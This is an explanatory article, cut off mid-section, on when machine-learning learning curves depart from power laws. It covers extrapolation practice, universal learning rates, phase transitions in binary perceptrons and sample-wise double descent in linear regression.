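# When learning curves do not follow a power law: small training sets, double descent in data size, and the limits of extrapolation

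## What a learning curve is and how a power law is extrapolated

In machine learning, a learning curve shows how a model's error on new data changes as its training set grows. Engineers use learning curves to decide how much data to collect and whether a large training run is worth its cost. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 studied how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of syllables.

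Those decisions usually rest on the assumption that the error falls as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and that the line continues past the last measurement. This works well for many systems. In others, the error stalls, drops suddenly or even rises as data accumulates, and a forecast from the straight part of the curve is inaccurate.

### The definition

A training set S_n consists of n examples, typically inputs paired with the right outputs, drawn independently from the same source. A learning algorithm turns S_n into a model, and a loss function scores each of the model's predictions. Some loss functions count mistakes, so the average loss is the error rate. Language models are usually scored with a loss that penalises them for giving a low probability to what actually came next. The model's risk is its average loss over everything the source could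 produce. Researchers can't compute the risk exactly, so they estimate it by the test error, which is the average loss on examples kept out of training.

Any single training set may be a lucky or unlucky draw. The learning curve therefore averages over the draw:

C(n) = the average, over random training sets S_n, of the risk of the model trained on S_n

When a theorem or experiment shows that more data makes a learner worse, the claim is normally about this average. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves on tabular data, estimates it by splitting each dataset many times, training on each split and taking the mean. Work on large neural networks is often less strict. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, trained each configuration with several learning rates and random seeds and kept only the run with the lowest loss. The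 resulting curve shows the best results and can be well below the average.

### Other curves with the same name

Many people also use "learning curve" for the plot of error against training time, where the data stays fixed and the algorithm makes more passes over it. Viering and Loog call this a training curve, and its shape can be quite different from that of a curve plotted against the number of examples. Novikov (2026) points out in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can shrink the remaining error by a constant factor at every step, which makes the training curve exponential, while the same learner's error falls only as a power law in the number of examples. A description of a curve as exponential or power-law therefore needs to specify what is on the horizontal axis.

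A learning curve's exponent also depends on whether the model size is fixed or chosen separately for each training set. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured both cases for German-to-English translation. With model size fixed, error fell as a power law plus a constant, with an exponent of 0.360 at 17 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 0.300 at 48 million. When they chose the best model size for each training set, the power law held over a longer range, but the exponent dropped to about 0.128. The fixed-size curves look steeper, but each levels off once the model runs out of capacity.

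*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports the same dependence in language models. Loss followed a power law in data, model size or compute only where the other two were not the bottleneck, and a model eight times larger needed roughly five times the data to keep limited data from worsening the loss. A formula that covers model size, data and compute together is usually called a scaling law, whereas C(n) varies only the amount of data.

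### The power law with a floor

The usual formula for a learning curve is

C(n) = E + a·n^(-c)

E is the irreducible error, the floor that the curve approaches as the amount of data grows without limit. It includes error from whatever is unpredictable in the data and, if the model's size stays fixed, from whatever that model cannot represent. The amplitude a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent c sets how fast error falls.

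Subtract the floor and take logarithms, and the formula becomes

log(C(n) − E) = log a − c·log n

The excess error, C(n) − E, is therefore a straight line with slope −c on log-log axes. Conversely, Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that if this slope is constant over some range, the excess error is a power law over that range.

Halving the excess takes 2^(1/c) times as much data, which is twice as much when c = 1, four times when c = 0.5, and about 1,000 times when c = 0.1. Small exponents are normal in deep learning. Hestness and colleagues found values between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language, images and speech, so each halving takes roughly 7 to 20,000 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues put the data exponent for language models at about 0.095, in a fit without a floor.

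The raw curve, which includes the floor E, is not straight on log-log axes. Its local exponent at a given n is the slope on those axes with the sign reversed. For a power law with a floor, the local exponent equals c·(C(n) − E)/C(n), so it starts near c and shrinks towards zero as C(n) approaches E. A shrinking local exponent may therefore come from a floor or from a change in c itself, and both explanations will often fit a handful of points.

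Novikov gives a simple model of why error can follow a power law. Suppose a task consists of many separate situations, and the learner masters each one the first time it appears. After n examples, the expected error is the total probability of the situations that have not yet appeared. If there are K equally common situations, this is about e^(-n/K), so the error falls exponentially. If instead there is a long tail of rare situations, with the k-th most common having a probability proportional to k^(-(1+β)), the error falls as a power law with c = β/(1+β). Novikov also shows that different mechanisms can give curves of the same shape, so a good fit does not identify the mechanism. This limits forecasts, because how far the power law continues depends on the mechanism. In a similar model by Zhao and Ren, if the tail is finite, the error falls as a power law at first and then exponentially.

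### Why anyone extrapolates

Large training runs take so much compute that it makes sense to learn what one can from small ones first. If data grows in step with model size, compute grows with the square of model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. The large run is the most expensive single item, but it does not account for most of the spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) notes that companies spend heavily on experiments at various scales before the final run begins.

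Picking whichever method does best on a small training set is risky because learning curves can cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Fitting the whole curve is meant to detect such crossings.

Extrapolating a learning curve with a power law goes back at least to 1993, when Cortes, Jackel and colleagues described in *Learning Curves* how they decided whether to spend three weeks training a new network for reading handwritten digits on 60,000 examples. They fitted a power law with a floor to three points from smaller training sets. The fit predicted that the new network's error would be less than half the old one's, so they ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

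Recent extrapolations can be very accurate. *Predict before you train*, a particle-physics paper, fitted a scaling law to runs of at most 3×10^18 arithmetic operations, then trained five larger models. Its forecasts missed the measured loss by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a fit to language models of 14 and 30 million parameters. The fit predicted the loss of models with up to 600 million parameters with a typical error of about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for the fit. Both papers use joint scaling laws, so neither tests a learning curve in n alone.

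### A worked extrapolation and what it assumes

Take a classifier with a known floor of 5% and three measured errors (the numbers are invented).

| Training examples | Test error | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 16,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 256,000 (forecast) | 6.25% | 1.25% |

Each fourfold increase in data halves the excess, so c = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. Going from 16,000 to 256,000 examples takes two more fourfold increases, so the excess halves twice more. The local exponent of the raw error falls from 0.4 at 1,000 examples to 0.1 at 256,000, although c stays the same.

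The forecast depends on assumptions, the biggest of which is that all four sizes lie in the same regime. If the 1,000-example point were still on an early plateau, where the model does little better than guess, the fitted slope would be too shallow and the forecast too pessimistic. If the curve changed slope somewhere after 16,000 examples, the three measurements would not show it.

The floor was also given. If an analyst assumes there is no floor and fits a straight line to the raw errors, the forecast for 256,000 examples becomes 3.9%, which is impossible because it is below the floor. In practice the analyst has to estimate the floor from the fit, and Lourie and colleagues found that such estimates vary wildly from one sample of small runs to the next. For their classifiers, Cortes and colleagues instead used the training error as well, which climbs towards the floor as n grows. They assumed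 that it climbs exactly as fast as the test error falls, so the average of the two errors gives the floor, E.

Finally, the training recipe has to stay the same at every size, which is hard because the best settings change with n. Both frozen settings and careless tuning can distort the curve. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not see a scaling law in their small models, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Implementation details matter too. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students followed one protocol with the same random seed, and the fitted exponent still differed by about 14% between students' implementations. With c near 0.5, a 14% change in the exponent changes the predicted excess by a factor of about 1.6 at a thousand times the data.

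### Monotone curves, convex curves and the main departures

A learning curve is monotone if it never rises, meaning C(n+1) ≤ C(n) for every n. It is convex if, on linear axes, it never goes above the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity is a precise way to state diminishing returns, because each added example helps no more than the one before. Yan and colleagues call a curve well-behaved if it is both monotone and convex, as a power law with a floor is.

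The main departures from it are these:

- Early plateau: with very few examples the error stays near the level of guessing, the first of three regions into which Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve.
- Exponential fall: each fixed number of added examples cuts the excess by the same factor, so error ends up below any power law.
- Sudden drop, or phase transition: error falls abruptly at a particular training set size, often after a plateau.
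- Peak, or sample-wise double descent: error falls, climbs to a maximum near the size at which the model can only just fit its training data, and falls again.
- Dip: error improves at first, then worsens with more data and never recovers.
- Late flattening: the decline slows at large n, because of the floor, a model too small for the data or a smaller exponent.

Peaks and dips make a learning curve non-monotonic, while a sudden drop or a plateau followed by a fall makes it non-convex. Exponential falls and late flattening violate neither property, so a curve can be monotonic and convex and still make a power-law forecast inaccurate.

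Ordinary methods on ordinary data produce some of these shapes. Ding fitted the power law with a floor to 1,648 curves from 18 tabular datasets, and in 77.7% of cases it explained more than 80% of the variation in error. This test is lenient because the fit has three free parameters and each curve has only seven training set sizes. Yet only 23.8% of the curves for lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes coefficients towards zero, passed. With its settings fixed, lasso set every coefficient to zero on small training sets and so always predicted the mean, which left the curve flat. Ridge regression, a similar method, passed in 47.5% of cases, and on a dataset of California house prices its error rose for a while as the training set grew.

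## Theory: how fast error can fall, and why it can stall first

Learning theorists study how fast error can fall as the training set grows without limit. Physicists and statisticians have analysed small models in enough detail to show how error behaves with finite training sets. Together, their work accounts for exponential falls, early plateaus and sudden drops, and offers some explanations of why power laws arise.

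### Why worst-case bounds do not give the shape of a curve

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the classical theory of learning, contains a formula that looks like a power law. It starts from a concept class, which is a set of classifiers that each sort inputs into two groups. The realizable case assumes that the class contains classifiers with error arbitrarily close to zero. The VC dimension of the class, d, is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) restates the central result that, if d is finite, the best possible guarantee on the expected error is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of training examples. If d is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee that the error shrinks at all.

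This guarantee has to hold for every data source, so it describes the worst source, which can change with n. A learning curve shows the error on one fixed source as n grows.

Worst-case error can nearly follow a power law even when the error for each data source falls exponentially. Suppose a learner is right about everything except one rare kind of input, which makes up a share p of the data, and gets that input wrong until the training set includes an example of it. After n training examples, the expected error is p(1−p)^n, which falls exponentially with n for any fixed p. The worst p for a given n is 1/(n+1), which gives an error of about 0.37/n, so a plot of the worst case at each n is close to a power law with exponent 1. With p = 1/11, the worst value for 10 examples, the error at 100 examples is about 0.0007%. The worst case for 100 examples is 0.37%, more than 500 times as high.

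Bousquet and colleagues point out that nobody measures the PAC rate in practice. Measuring it would require training on many data sources and keeping only the worst error at each n. Viering and Loog object on the same grounds to papers that cite PAC bounds as a reason to expect power laws. The actual curve only has to stay below the bound, so it can fall much faster or fluctuate on the way down.

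### Three long-run rates

Bousquet and colleagues studied how fast error falls for each fixed source instead of in the worst case, and called this universal learning. In this setting, a concept class is learnable at rate R(n) if some algorithm has an expected error of at most C·R(cn) for every realizable source, where the constants C and c may depend on the source. PAC learning requires the same constants for every source.

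They then proved that the best achievable rate for any class with at least three classifiers is exponential (e^(-n)), 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. No such class has an optimal rate of, say, 1/√n or 1/n².

"Arbitrarily slow" means that the error still goes to zero for every source, but for any algorithm and any rate, however slow, there is a source for which the error exceeds that rate at infinitely many training set sizes. *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (2026) and *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) use the same notion in other settings, and the second states that, as a consequence, there is no upper bound on the speed of decay.

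The exponential case is easiest to see when the class is finite. Let ε be the smallest error among the classifiers that make any errors. Each of these classifiers gets n random examples all right with probability at most (1−ε)^n, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most the number of classifiers times (1−ε)^n. If a learner outputs any classifier consistent with its training set, its error therefore falls exponentially with n, and this bound falls faster when ε is larger.

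Error can fall exponentially for infinite classes too. Take classifiers that label a positive whole number "high" if it reaches some cut-off and "low" otherwise. A good learner puts the cut-off at the smallest number labelled "high" in the training set, or calls everything "low" if there is none. Any fixed source with "high" examples has a smallest "high" number that it can produce. Once that number is in the training set, the error is zero, and the chance that it is still missing shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

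On the real line, there may be no smallest "high" number. With n examples spread evenly over an interval, the nearest one above the cut-off is typically about 1/n away, and the data don't show where the cut-off lies between that example and the nearest one below it. The best possible rate here is therefore 1/n.

The third rate applies, for example, when the class contains every possible labelling of the whole numbers. The learner cannot infer the label of 8 from the label of 7, so it can only memorise, and how fast its error falls depends entirely on how much of the data consists of numbers that rarely occur.

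### The two games that decide the rate

Bousquet and colleagues also worked out which classes fall into which group, using two games between a learner and an adversary.

In the simpler game, the adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true label. The adversary may declare every prediction wrong, as long as some classifier in the class agrees with all the labels revealed so far. A Littlestone tree is a plan for the adversary that lists which input to name first, which to name next after each of the two possible labels, and so on. If the plan never runs out, whichever labels come up, the tree is infinite and the adversary can force a mistake in every round. A class without an infinite Littlestone tree is learnable at an exponential rate.

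With cut-offs on the real line, the adversary can name 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and keep halving the interval forever. This fails when the cut-offs are positive whole numbers. Suppose the adversary opens with 1,000 and the learner predicts "low". The adversary must then say "high" to make the prediction wrong, which leaves only 1,000 possible cut-offs, so the game soon ends. A larger opening number makes the game longer but never endless. Having an infinite tree is therefore a stronger condition than having finite trees of every depth.

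The outcome of the harder game determines whether the rate is 1/n or arbitrarily slow. In round k the adversary names k inputs, and all 2^k ways of labelling them must still be possible. A plan that lets the adversary continue forever is called an infinite VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone), and a class that has one can be learned only at arbitrarily slow rates. With real cut-offs, the adversary loses in round two, because no cut-off makes the smaller of two numbers "high" and the larger one "low". The adversary can continue forever if the class contains all labellings, by naming new numbers each round.

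| Concept class | VC dimension | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on the whole numbers | 1 | exponential |
| Cut-offs on the real line | 1 | 1/n |
| Any labelling inside one of infinitely many finite blocks, "low" everywhere else | infinite | exponential |
| Every labelling of the whole numbers | infinite | arbitrarily slow |

The VC dimension does not predict the rate in either direction. The class in the third row, whose blocks have sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, has infinite VC dimension and so is not PAC learnable. But once the learner sees a single "high" example, it knows which block matters, and only finitely many classifiers remain.

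### Noise, other losses and ordinary training

Real data rarely allow a perfect classifier, so the realizable case is a serious restriction. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, removed it for two-group classification. They measured the excess error over the best that the class can do and found four possible rates:

- A finite class has an exponential rate.
- An infinite class without an infinite Littlestone tree comes as close to exponential as one likes without reaching it. For example, e^(-n/log n) is achievable.
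- A class with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree beats 1/√n, but by no margin that anyone can fix in advance.
- A class with an infinite VCL tree requires arbitrarily slow rates.

Under the third rate, the excess error for every source eventually becomes small compared with 1/√n, but no algorithm can guarantee even n^(-0.51) for all sources. So with noisy labels, this theory gives no definite power law for such a class.

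These rates are for the best possible algorithm. Most practical training looks for a model with low error on the training set, and its error on new data can fall more slowly. Suppose, in the whole-number cut-off example, that every number in the data is "low". A learner that puts the cut-off just above the largest number it has seen makes no training errors, but it is wrong about all larger numbers, and its error falls only as about 1/n. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) shows that, with noisy data, the VC dimension does matter for learners that minimise training error. If ties between equally good classifiers can be broken in the worst way, error falls exponentially for finite classes, slightly faster than 1/√n for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slowly for classes with infinite VC dimension.

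In regression, too, two reasonable methods can have differently shaped learning curves on the same data. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies the choice among M fixed predictors under squared loss. If we pick the predictor with the lowest training error, excess error falls exponentially with n on every fixed problem, but the worst-case excess is of order √(log M / n), whereas other methods achieve log M / n. Several methods that achieve this better worst case by mixing predictions lose the exponential curve, but Q-aggregation keeps both. Høgsgaard and colleagues also proved that no method can have both in full when the set of predictors is infinite. A good worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't show which method's error falls faster on a given problem.

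*Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* studies classification with more than two labels under a stricter definition than universal learning, and again finds that error can fall at exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow rates. Under that definition, only finite hypothesis classes have exponential rates when there are two labels, but some infinite classes can have them when there are many.

### One algorithm with two shapes

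The data source can change the shape of the learning curve even when the algorithm stays the same. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Its curve is known exactly in two simple cases, which Viering and Loog take from Cover and Hart and from Peterson.

In the first case, two equally common classes lie so far apart that any training example of the right class is closer to a test point than every example of the wrong one. The classifier then fails only if all n training examples come from the wrong class. This has probability 2^(-n), so the error falls exponentially as n grows.

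In the second case the classes overlap. Inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input x belongs to class A with probability x. The expected error is

C(n) = 1/3 + (3n+5) / (2(n+1)(n+2)(n+3))

The excess over the floor of 1/3 approaches 1.5/n² for large n, so this is a power law with exponent 2.

| n | Error, separated classes | Error, overlapping classes | Excess over 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
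| 1 | 50% | 50% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 36.3% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34.4% | 1.0% |
| 100 | about 10^(-28)% | 33.35% | 0.014% |

Even this exact curve is not a straight line on log-log axes at small n. The excess falls with an average exponent of 1.2 between 1 and 10 examples, and 1.85 between 10 and 100. A straight line fitted to the excess at 1 and 10 examples would therefore overestimate the excess at 100 about fourfold. The floor also depends on the method. Always guessing the more likely class, if the probabilities were known, would give an error of 1/4. The nearest-neighbour method has a higher floor because the neighbour is a random draw from the overlapping classes, and its noise never averages out.

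Viering and Loog also describe an analysis by Schwartz and colleagues of learners whose inputs and labels are all binary. For large n, the learning curve is exponential, with a speed set by the difference in error between the best model and the second best. As that difference goes to zero, the curve becomes a power law. The approximations deviated quite a bit from the group's own simulations, so the exact predictions are less reliable than the mechanism. A separate experiment with neural networks on four synthetic problems gave consistent results. Exponential curves fitted best on the problems with binary features and power laws on those with real-valued features, though it wasn't always clear that one fit was significantly better.

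### Data that set the exponent

None of this explains why the exponents in deep learning are mostly well below 0.5. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) notes that an ordinary model with a fixed number of parameters, trained on more data points than it has parameters, has an exponent of 1/2 or 1, depending on the loss. He conjectures that other exponents require data of unbounded complexity, which no fixed number of parameters can capture.

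To show that this is enough, Hutter analysed a learner like the one in Novikov's model, which masters each situation the first time it appears. The situations here are features, such as words. If feature i has probability θ_i, the expected error is

C(n) = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

Each term decays exponentially at its own rate. The terms for common features become negligible early and those for rare features late, so the sum can fall much more slowly than any single term.

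The formula given earlier for the exponent, c = β/(1+β), comes from the total probability of the features the learner has not yet seen. After n examples, the learner has probably seen every feature with a probability well above 1/n and missed those well below it. If the i-th most common feature has a probability proportional to i^(-(1+β)), a Zipf distribution, then the border between seen and unseen features lies near i = n^(1/(1+β)). The features beyond rank i have a total probability proportional to i^(-β), so the error at this border is proportional to n^(-β/(1+β)).

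With β = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and with β = 0.1 it is 0.091, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models. The match is suggestive, but β could have taken any value. As β approaches zero, so does the exponent, which gives a concrete example of the arbitrarily slow rates in the previous theory. Here the class includes all labellings, and a heavy enough tail of rare features can make error fall more slowly than any rate promised in advance.

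If the probability of feature i falls exponentially with i, the error still follows a power law, 1/n. Equally common features give an exponential curve when the labels are noiseless. Noisy labels remove that curve because the learner has to average out the noise, which adds a term of order 1/√n or 1/n to the error.

Hutter also tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, whose frequencies were close to a Zipf distribution. A power law fitted the resulting curve reasonably well over the range of n that most people would measure. At larger n, the true error fell faster than the fitted line because the sample contains only finitely many different words.

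The learner in this model never generalises from one feature to another, and Hutter calls it totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning.

### Slow starts

The theories so far describe how error behaves when n is large. In several other models, the error barely changes at first, although nothing is wrong with the learner.

Gaussian process regression is one such case. It starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it as data arrive. Its length scale is the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Viering and Loog report an observation by Williams and Vivarelli that the learning curve often has two regimes. At first the training points lie far apart, and each one removes uncertainty only in its own neighbourhood, so every point helps by the same amount and the error falls linearly with the number of points. Once the neighbourhoods overlap, each new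 point helps less than the last, and the error falls more slowly. The first regime lasts longer when the length scale is shorter.

Error that falls linearly with the number of training points looks at first like a plateau on log-log axes. Suppose, for illustration, that each point removes 0.1% of the initial error. After 10 points, 99% of the error is left, and after 100 points, 90%. A power law fitted to those two measurements has an exponent of 0.04 and predicts that 82% will be left after 1,000 points. By then, points scattered at random would have covered about 63% of the range, and the error would be far lower than predicted.

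The later part of the curve can bend too. Sollich and Halees derived approximate power laws for the error before and after the bend for some covariance functions, which set how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. While the error is well above the noise in the data, the exponent is r−1, where r describes how quickly the components of the covariance function shrink. Once the error is well below the noise, the exponent is (r−1)/r. For a standard rough process with r = 2, it drops from 1 to 1/2. A forecaster who measured only the part before the bend would expect 100 times as much data to cut the error 100-fold, but after the bend it cuts the error only 10-fold. With r = 1+β, the second formula is the same as Hutter's, although this learner, unlike Hutter's, generalises.

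These results average over problems drawn from the process's starting distribution, whereas C(n) is defined for one fixed problem. They also assume that this distribution is correct.

Layered structure in the data can cause a much longer stall. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial data generated from a class label through L levels of rules. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely rules for replacing it with a short group of lower-level symbols. The network receives only the bottom level and has to recover the class label.

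To do this, it first needs to discover which groups of bottom-level symbols stand for the same hidden symbol. The clue is that such groups have the same correlation with the label. The variance of these correlations is about 1/(v³m^(L+1)), and the variance of the sampling noise in estimating them is about 1/(v²mn). The two are equal when

n = v·m^L

The network can't distinguish the clue from the noise until the training set reaches that size. It can then work out the lowest level, which makes the next one easier, and it soon learns the whole structure. The learning curve is therefore S-shaped, with error falling most steeply near v·m^L examples. Each extra level makes the stall m times longer, so with v = m = 25, the threshold rises from about 15,600 examples for two levels to about 390,000 for three.

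Cagnetta and colleagues then gave the rules at one level a Zipf distribution. The S-shaped curve became a power law with Hutter's exponent, β/(1+β), but only for n well above v·m^(L−1). In these classification tasks, the hierarchy determines how long the slow start lasts, and the rare rules determine the slope afterwards. Deep convolutional networks trained on such data followed the predicted curves closely.

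### Sudden jumps

A sudden drop in error is called a "phase transition", a term from physics for changes such as the freezing of water. The standard example in learning is the perceptron with binary weights. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron, each of whose N weights is +1 or −1, labels random inputs, and a "student" of the same kind tries to recover the teacher's weights from the labelled examples.

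Viering and Loog credit Györgyi with the first rigorous demonstration of a phase transition in this setting. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby developed the theory further, as did Haussler and colleagues, among others. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) restates the main result, which is that the student's error falls gradually at first, then drops abruptly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight.

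A rough count shows why. There are 2^N possible students, and about e^(0.42N) of them disagree with the teacher on roughly a quarter of all inputs. Each of these gets a random example right with probability 0.75, or e^(-0.29). After αN examples, the expected number still consistent with the data is therefore about

e^((0.42 − 0.29α)N)

For large N, the average number of students that are wrong a quarter of the time but still fit the training set is enormous if α is below 1.45 and practically zero if α is above it. Students nearer to the teacher, or further away, disappear at a smaller α, so once these are gone only the teacher's own weights are left. The error cannot shrink through 10%, 5% and 1%, because no students with those errors remain. The average gives only an upper limit on the threshold, since a few lucky training sets inflate it, and the full calculation lowers the threshold to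 1.245. With continuous weights, there are always students that differ very slightly from the teacher, so the error can shrink smoothly.

Viering and Loog describe the typical curve in this literature as a long plateau at the level of guessing, followed by a jump. The basic binary perceptron doesn't quite fit, because its error starts falling before the jump. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* more accurately describes the change as one from poor to perfect generalization.

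Viering and Loog built an example in which the error does plateau at the level of guessing. Each input has 100 features, of which 99 are pure noise and the last is the correct label (+1 or −1) divided by 100. The learner is a linear classifier that fits the labels by least squares and, if several solutions fit equally well, takes the one with the smallest weights. With fewer than 100 examples, the noise features are enough to fit every label, and the learner relies mainly on them because the informative feature would need a weight of 100. With 100 or more examples, the noise features alone no longer fit every label exactly, and the error drops abruptly.

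### Why real transitions should be more gradual

The jump in the binary perceptron is exact only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of weights and the number of examples both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Hohm (2026) explains why in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*. In a system with finitely many parts, each with finitely many possible states, the quantities of interest are finite sums of smooth functions, which have no jumps. Even a bucket of water has no true discontinuity at 0°C, but because it contains about 10^25 molecules, the change is too sharp to distinguish from one.

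The perceptron's average error falls more gradually when it has fewer weights. With 20 weights, the expected number of students that get a quarter of inputs wrong is about 2.4 at 1.3 examples per weight and 0.4 at 1.6. Some training sets will have eliminated all of these students by 1.6 and others won't, so the average error falls over a wide range. With 10,000 weights, the expected number drops from e^430 to e^(-440) between the same two points.

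According to Viering and Loog, both Sompolinsky and Opper expected the theory's sharp transitions to be more gradual in real settings. Finite size alone is a weak reason to expect this of modern networks, many of which have billions of weights. The theory's other assumptions matter more: weights restricted to a few values, random inputs, and a student that can match the teacher exactly. Sporre relaxed the last assumption in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* by making the teacher larger than the student, which has the same effect as adding noise to the data. With a little noise, the perceptron's error still dropped suddenly, but no longer to the lowest achievable level. With more noise, it declined smoothly.

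The jump also assumes thermal equilibrium, meaning that training has had enough time to explore the possible weights. An actual training run can stop earlier and miss the perfect solution even when the data are sufficient to determine it. Clear cases are therefore scarce in applications, and Viering and Loog cite only one applied paper as a distinct example of an intermediate plateau.

### From possible shapes to a particular network

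These results show that a sensible learner on a fixed data source can produce an exponential curve, a power law with almost any exponent, a long stall or a sudden drop, so none of these is by itself a sign of a faulty experiment.

They are much less useful for predicting what a given deep network will do. The three-rate theorem describes the limit of unlimited data, and its constants depend on the source. Taken literally, it puts every network on a real computer in the exponential group, because weights stored with finite precision have only finitely many settings. But for a network with 17 million 16-bit weights, the bound for finite classes would guarantee nothing until the training set reached about 19 billion examples, even if every imperfect setting were wrong on at least 1% of inputs. Below that size, the theorem is compatible with a plateau, a power law or any other curve.

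To use the models that do give exponents, we need to know which feature of the data matters, and that can change with the task. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of layered data to predict the next symbol instead of the label, the long-run exponent came from the hierarchy, and the Zipf distribution now affected only local details of the curve. Word frequencies alone are therefore a poor basis for predicting how a language model's loss will fall. For natural text and images, nobody knows the equivalents of v, m and L, so the length of a stall and the slope after it have to be measured.

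## Theory: double descent in linear regression as the training set grows

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. It is simple enough that theorists can calculate the whole learning curve, including the peak of sample-wise double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the largest training set size at which the model can still fit its data exactly. Deep networks can have this peak too, but in linear regression we can trace its cause step by step.

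### The set-up

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses a very simple case. Each input x has d independent features, all with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Such inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. The label is

y = ⟨x, β⟩ + noise

where β is the list of d true weights, ⟨x, β⟩ is the weighted sum of the features, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The squared length of β, written ‖β‖², is the sum of the squared weights. The true relationship is linear, so the peak does not come from using the wrong kind of model.

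Least squares minimizes the total squared error on the n training examples. If n is larger than d, only one set of weights does this. If n is smaller than d, infinitely many sets of weights fit every label exactly, and the minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest length. Gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at the same solution, because each step only adds a linear combination of the training inputs.

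The lowest possible squared error is σ², the variance of the noise. Because the features are independent and have variance 1, the error above σ² equals the squared distance between the estimated and true weights.

### Fewer examples than features

The vector β has d dimensions, but the n training inputs span only an n-dimensional subspace. The data contain no information about the part of β outside that subspace, and the minimum-norm solution sets that part to zero. On average, a random n-dimensional subspace captures a fraction n/d of β's squared length, so the missing part adds (1 − n/d)‖β‖² to the excess error. This term decreases linearly as n grows.

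The learner also fits the noise in the labels, which pushes the weights away from their true values. Call the resulting squared error σ²T_n, and suppose one more example arrives. Its label differs from the current prediction partly because of noise, and this part has variance σ²(1 + T_n): σ² from the new label and σ²T_n from the errors already in the weights. The learner has to remove the whole difference without spoiling its fit to the old examples. It can therefore change the weights only along the part of the new input that lies outside the old span, which has a squared length of about d − n. The shorter that part is, the further the weights have to move:

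T_(n+1) ≈ T_n + (1 + T_n)/(d − n)

Starting from T_0 = 0, this gives T_n ≈ n/(d − n) for large d. The total for n < d is then

excess error ≈ (1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²·n/(d − n)

The first term shrinks to zero as n approaches d, while the second grows without limit.

Statisticians usually split this error into bias, the error of the average estimate over many training sets, and variance, the scatter around that average. The bias here, (1 − n/d)²‖β‖², falls with each added example. The variance contains the exploding noise term and a bounded term, (n/d)(1 − n/d)‖β‖², which arises because different training sets span different subspaces. The bias and the bounded term add up to the first term of the formula.

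### More examples than features

Once n exceeds d, the inputs span the whole space and the bias is zero. No set of weights can match all the noisy labels any more, so least squares has to compromise between them, and some of the noise averages out. The excess error for n > d is about

σ²/(n/d − 1)

For n much larger than d this is close to σ²d/n, a power law with exponent 1.

Both formulas are approximations for large d. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved exact versions, in which d − n becomes d − n − 1 on one side of the threshold and n − d becomes n − d − 1 on the other. At n = d − 1, d and d + 1, the expected error is infinite. Each training set still gives a finite error, but a few give errors so large that the average does not converge. The measured peak is therefore always finite, and its height at those three sizes depends on how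 many training sets the experimenter averaged over and how large the largest error was.

### Why the threshold is so sensitive to noise

The training inputs form a matrix X with one row per example. Its singular values measure how much the inputs vary in different directions. Least squares in effect divides by the corresponding singular value when it estimates β along a direction, so a tiny singular value turns a little noise into a large error. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one, summarises this sensitivity.

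Suppose there are 1,000 features and 999 examples. The next input has a squared length of about 1,000, but only about 1 of that lies outside the span of the earlier inputs. The new input covers the last missing direction, but its component in that direction is so small that the weights must change a lot to fit the noise in its label.

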